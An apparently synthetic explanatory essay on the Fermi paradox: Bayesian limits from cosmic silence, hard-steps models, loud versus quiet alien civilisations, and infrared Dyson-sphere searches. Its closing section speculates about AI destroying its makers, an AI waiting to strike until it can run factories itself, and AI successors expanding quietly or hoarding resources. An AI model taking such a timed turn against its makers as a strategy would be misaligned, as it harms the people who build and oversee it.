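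Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that settlement would spread by slow diffusion, and that some civilisations might build machines to hunt the probes. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) reviews this debate and cites simulations in which the hunters barely reduced the number of probes. In other models, colonies sometimes stop founding new ones, which leaves large empty regions that could include Earth. Kipping suggests this is less likely for machines than for settlers looking for pleasant planets, since machines can probably use many more kinds of world.

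Fact A also rules out less than it seems to. We can be confident that no aliens have used the Earth's material to build solar panels, but a dormant probe the size of a car could be in the asteroid belt without anyone knowing.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, extended the argument to other galaxies. They imagined taking Mercury apart to build solar collectors around the Sun, then using the power to launch self-copying probes at every galaxy within reach. Their abstract calls this "a relatively simple task for a star-spanning civilisation". The Sun produces enough energy for the launches in six hours. The engineering is speculative, but even if they underestimated the energy a thousandfold, the launches would need less than a year of the Sun's output. The absence of visitors could therefore be evidence about millions of galaxies as well as our own.

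### What silence can rule out

Let $N$ be the expected number of civilisations that arose where and when we could have seen them expand, and let $q$ be the chance that any one of them expands visibly. If they are independent, the chance that we see none is about

$$P(\text{silence})\approx e^{-qN}.$$

The probability of silence falls to 5% when $qN$ is 3. Silence therefore limits $qN$ to below about 3 at the 95% confidence level, but it does not determine $q$ on its own.

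| Expected civilisations ($N$) | Highest $q$ compatible with silence (95% level) | Chance of silence if $q$ is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Effectively zero |
| 100 | 3% | About 1 in $5\times10^{21}$ |
| 10 | 30% | 0.7% |
| 1 | No limit | 61% |
| 0.001 | No limit | 99.95% |

If 10,000 civilisations arose within view and we see none, visible expansion must be extremely rare. But if the expected number is 0.001, we would almost certainly see none even if every civilisation expanded.

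How much silence should change someone's mind about $q$ therefore depends on what they already thought about $N$. Suppose someone gives even odds to $N$ being 10,000 or 0.001 and, independently, even odds to $q$ being 50% or zero. Silence eliminates only the combination of many civilisations and a high $q$. The other three remain about equally likely, so the probability of the high $q$ falls from 50% to 33%. It would fall only to 47% if the person had been 90% sure that civilisations were rare, but to 9% if they had been 90% sure that they were common.

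A single cause could stop every civilisation from spreading, just as one could stop all of the hundred groups that might build a successor. If there is a 10% chance that travel between stars is impossible, the chance that we see no civilisations is at least 10%, however many there are.

Even with a good estimate of $q$, we would not know how often succession happens, because succession and expansion can each occur without the other. We would also notice an expanding civilisation only if it lasted long enough and used enough energy.

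### How many others should we expect?

People often estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying a series of factors, such as how many stars have planets and how often life begins on a suitable planet. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that much of the puzzle comes from using a single best guess for each factor. ("Fermi paradox" is the usual name for the conflict between expecting many civilisations and seeing none.)

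Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the averages gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about $4\times10^{-44}$. But several factors could be very small at once, and a simulation that drew each factor from its full range produced an empty galaxy 21% of the time.

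Using their own ranges for the real factors, they got an average of 27 million detectable civilisations in the galaxy but a median of only 0.32. Before taking the silence into account, they put the probability that we are alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. Taking it into account raises the probability to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe, depending on the observations included.

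Sandberg and colleagues get 99.6% from the fact that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy, using a formula in which civilisations that arise go on to settle it. That amounts to assuming a high $q$. It would therefore be circular to use the 99.6% to argue that civilisations are rare, and then conclude that the silence is no evidence against a high $q$. The 52% figure can be used in this argument without circularity.

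Most of the uncertainty in Sandberg and colleagues' calculation is about how easily life begins. They let the rate vary so widely that one standard deviation covers 50 powers of ten, because nobody knows how the first living things formed, and a process that needs many molecules to come together by chance could be extremely rare. They report that their conclusion could change if the uncertainty about the steps leading to intelligence were below about seven powers of ten. Finding life on Mars that had started independently of life on Earth would greatly reduce that uncertainty, and would make the absence of visible civilisations much stronger evidence against visible expansion.

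Other researchers have looked for clues in the timing of evolution on Earth. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 that intelligence required several *hard steps*. His later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), defines these as steps that are against the odds in the time available. If a planet stays habitable for a time $T$ and needs $n$ hard steps, then

$$P(\text{all the steps happen in time})\propto T^{n}.$$

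With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce intelligence.

The model also predicts that hard steps will look evenly spaced on the few planets that succeed. Suppose a burglar has an hour to pick five locks, each of which would normally take days. In the rare cases where he succeeds, he will on average have spent about ten minutes on each lock and have ten minutes left, even if some locks are much harder than others. In general, $n$ locks divide the hour into $n+1$ parts that are about equal on average.

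Researchers can use this pattern to estimate the number of steps. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives Earth a total of 5.4 billion years in which complex life can appear and survive. About 1.1 billion of these are left, which suggests about four hard steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests more than 12. The method is rough, since the two estimates differ so much.

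If Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are right that some steps would usually take longer than the Earth's lifetime, $N$ could be tiny. If Mills and colleagues are right that life only had to wait for a hospitable surface, $N$ could be much larger, and the silence is harder to explain if $q$ is high. Waiting for suitable conditions could explain the silence only if it took far longer on nearly all of the planets that are much older than Earth. Kipping points out that the star Kepler-444 is about 11 billion years old and has five small, probably rocky planets. Planets of that age had a head start on Earth of more than six billion years.

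### Civilisations that prevent latecomers

Hanson and colleagues offer a different way to reconcile silence with a high $q$. They divide civilisations into "quiet" ones and "loud" ones, which expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the regions they control. Loud civilisations also prevent others like us from arising in those regions. Anyone who sees no other civilisations must therefore live where no loud civilisation has reached.

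Their argument begins with the puzzle of why humans are here so early. About 95% of stars will last longer than the Sun, some of them about 2,000 times as long. If planets around these stars remain habitable, the hard-steps formula implies that they are much more likely than Earth to produce advanced life. With six hard steps, a planet habitable for ten times as long as Earth has a million times the chance. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are few hard steps and planets don't stay habitable for very long.

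If loud civilisations will soon fill the universe, species like ours have to appear before that happens, which would explain why we appeared so early.

The model has three inputs. The first is the number of hard steps, which determines how quickly the rate of new civilisations rises. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle estimate. The second is how common loud civilisations are, which they estimate by treating today as a typical date for one to begin. The third is how fast loud civilisations expand, which they estimate from the fact that we don't see any.

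Speed matters because we can see a loud civilisation only after its light has arrived and before its settlers have. If one starts at a distance $d$ and expands at speed $v$, and we ignore the expansion of space, this period lasts

$$\frac{d}{v}-\frac{d}{c},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. For a civilisation that starts a billion light-years away and expands at a tenth of the speed of light, we would have nine billion years to see it coming. At half the speed of light we would have one billion years, and at 90% only about 110 million. If loud civilisations were common but slow, most observers would see huge changed regions in the sky. If they are fast, most observers see nothing, because almost everyone who could have seen them is too late to exist.

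Hanson and colleagues conclude that loud civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light and already control 40–50% of the universe. They estimate that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one between 200 million and two billion years from now.

However, $q$ can't be high in the model if our galaxy is crowded. There is roughly one loud civilisation per million galaxies in the model. For even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy, there would have to be more than 10,000 quiet civilisations per loud one, so $q$ would be below 0.01%. For one to be active in our galaxy now, assuming each lasts a million years, the ratio would have to be above ten million. A high $q$ is compatible with the absence of visible alien civilisations because civilisations are rare in any one galaxy, even though the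 universe contains many.

These predictions call for caution because the evidence that loud civilisations exist is entirely indirect, and much of it comes from the claim that humans are early. If Mills and colleagues are right about hard steps, that claim is much weaker. *Solar Hegemony* (2025) also explores the possibility that planets around small stars support observers for only a short part of the star's life, perhaps because the planets' geological activity stops. Humans would then be less early than they seem. Hanson and colleagues reply that advanced life might also arise on ocean planets, where many of the proposed obstacles wouldn't matter.

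Kipping tried to avoid assuming any hard steps. His model's only inputs are the rate at which galaxies produce self-spreading "infections", the speed at which the infections travel, and the date from which they could begin. If they travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, they would fill half the universe by now even if only one galaxy in a million had ever produced one. At nearly the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough.

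Because of the observer selection effect, we would find ourselves in an uninfected part of the universe even if 99.9% of it were full. The fact that we are still here therefore does not straightforwardly show that even fewer galaxies have produced an infection. Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, we should reason as if we were a random pick from the observers who actually exist. All of those observers live in uninfected regions, so our being in one is little evidence of how full the universe is.

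Under the *self-indication assumption*, we should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Kipping assumes that observers and infections become more common together, so the number of observers is proportional to

$$\lambda e^{-k\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate of infections and $e^{-k\lambda}$ is the part of the universe that they haven't reached. The constant $k$ depends on their speed and starting date. The product is largest when $k\lambda=1$, which means that infections have filled about 63% of the universe. This is close to what Hanson and colleagues predict, but it isn't independent confirmation. Kipping calls the weighting a heuristic, and no theory of this kind of reasoning has won general acceptance.

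### Looking for waste heat

Astronomers can look for large civilisations without knowing what they want. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with solar collectors. This arrangement is now called a Dyson sphere, though it need not be a solid shell. The collectors would block starlight, and the energy the civilisation used would end up as heat, so a galaxy full of Dyson spheres would be dimmer in visible light and brighter in the infrared.

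Roger Griffith and colleagues looked for this effect in about 100,000 galaxies in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015). As Sandberg and colleagues summarise the results, no galaxy had a civilisation using more than 85% of its starlight, and only a few could have had one using more than half. The search couldn't detect much lower use because dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared.

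*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) models each galaxy's whole spectrum, from ultraviolet to infrared, to distinguish dust from swarms. Dust that glows brightly should also redden the galaxy's visible light in a predictable way, whereas swarms need not. To test the method, the team added simulated swarms of different sizes to data from 129 nearby galaxies. In galaxies that were forming few new stars, the method could detect swarms that captured only 4–5% of the starlight.

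They found no sign of swarms in the real data and conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms capturing a quarter of their light. The rule about $qN$ gives a similar figure. If a search would always find a swarm, seeing none in 129 galaxies would limit swarms to about 3/129, or 2.3%, of galaxies. The published limit is slightly higher because detection isn't perfect.

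Another search in 2026, by Huang and colleagues, covered about 20,000 galaxies and set limits of 1.7–2.9% of a typical galaxy's starlight. Curtis and colleagues object that it left out galaxies whose infrared colours resemble those of a burst of star formation or an active black hole. A galaxy full of swarms might have the same colours, so the search could have excluded it.

These results are good evidence that civilisations using much of a galaxy's light are uncommon nearby, but much weaker evidence about civilisations that use less. A successor that enclosed 100 million average stars in a galaxy of 100 billion would capture only 0.1% of the light, which is below even the best of these limits. The galaxies are also not fully independent tests if civilisations spread between them. In the model of Hanson and colleagues, a loud civilisation near enough to fill many of the galaxies in a nearby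 survey would probably have reached us too.

Searches of individual stars can find much smaller civilisations, but they are prone to false alarms. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, searched about five million stars and picked out seven small, dim red ones with more infrared light than the team could easily explain. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) then reported radio sources close to three of them in the sky. A distant, dusty galaxy behind each of these three stars could produce both the radio waves and the extra infrared light.

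*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) examined nine of the project's candidates and found significant contamination in two. The evidence of contamination was suggestive for one more and marginal for four, and the remaining two showed no obvious contamination. Those two deserve a closer look, but they are still weak evidence for aliens. If only one star in a million lines up by chance with a dusty galaxy, a search of five million stars should produce about five false alarms.

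### Could AI explain the silence?

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett suggested that AI might be a "great filter" (a barrier that almost no lineage gets past), ending civilisations before they settle other planets. He estimated that technological civilisations would typically last less than 200 years, which would leave very few for us to detect at any one time.

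But an AI that destroys its makers may survive them, and if it expands, it will be as visible as they would have been. Suppose 10,000 civilisations arose within view and AI destroyed all of them, but 1% of the AIs expanded. We would then expect to see 100 expanding AIs, and the chance of seeing none would be about $4\times10^{-44}$. For seeing none to be reasonably likely, fewer than about three in 10,000 could expand. Garrett's proposal therefore works only if nearly every AI dies out or never expands, much as Hart's opponents had to assume that nearly every species loses interest in travel.

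An AI that destroyed its makers while it still depended on their factories and power stations could die with them. This might be a common way for civilisations to end, but it would explain why we see no alien civilisations only if it happened almost every time. An AI that could plan ahead would have a strong reason to wait until it could run the factories itself.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) starts from the point at which a civilisation's machines can run their own industry. Civilisations that pass this point should still expand, but might do so quietly, with small probes and little waste heat. Not seeing a frontier of expansion would then be weak evidence that no one is expanding. The paper recommends more effort to search for alien artefacts, which could include examining detailed images of the Moon.

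Quiet expansion would explain the silence more easily than universal extinction, but it fits poorly with a successor that gathers as many resources as it can. Stars radiate almost all their energy into empty space, and a successor that didn't collect it would give up by far the largest supply within reach. It might have good reasons, such as modest goals or a wish to hide from rivals. But if even one quiet expander began collecting starlight on a large scale, it could outgrow the others and become visible to us. If $N$ is large, the silence is therefore evidence against successors that seek as many resources as possible, whether or not quieter ones are common.
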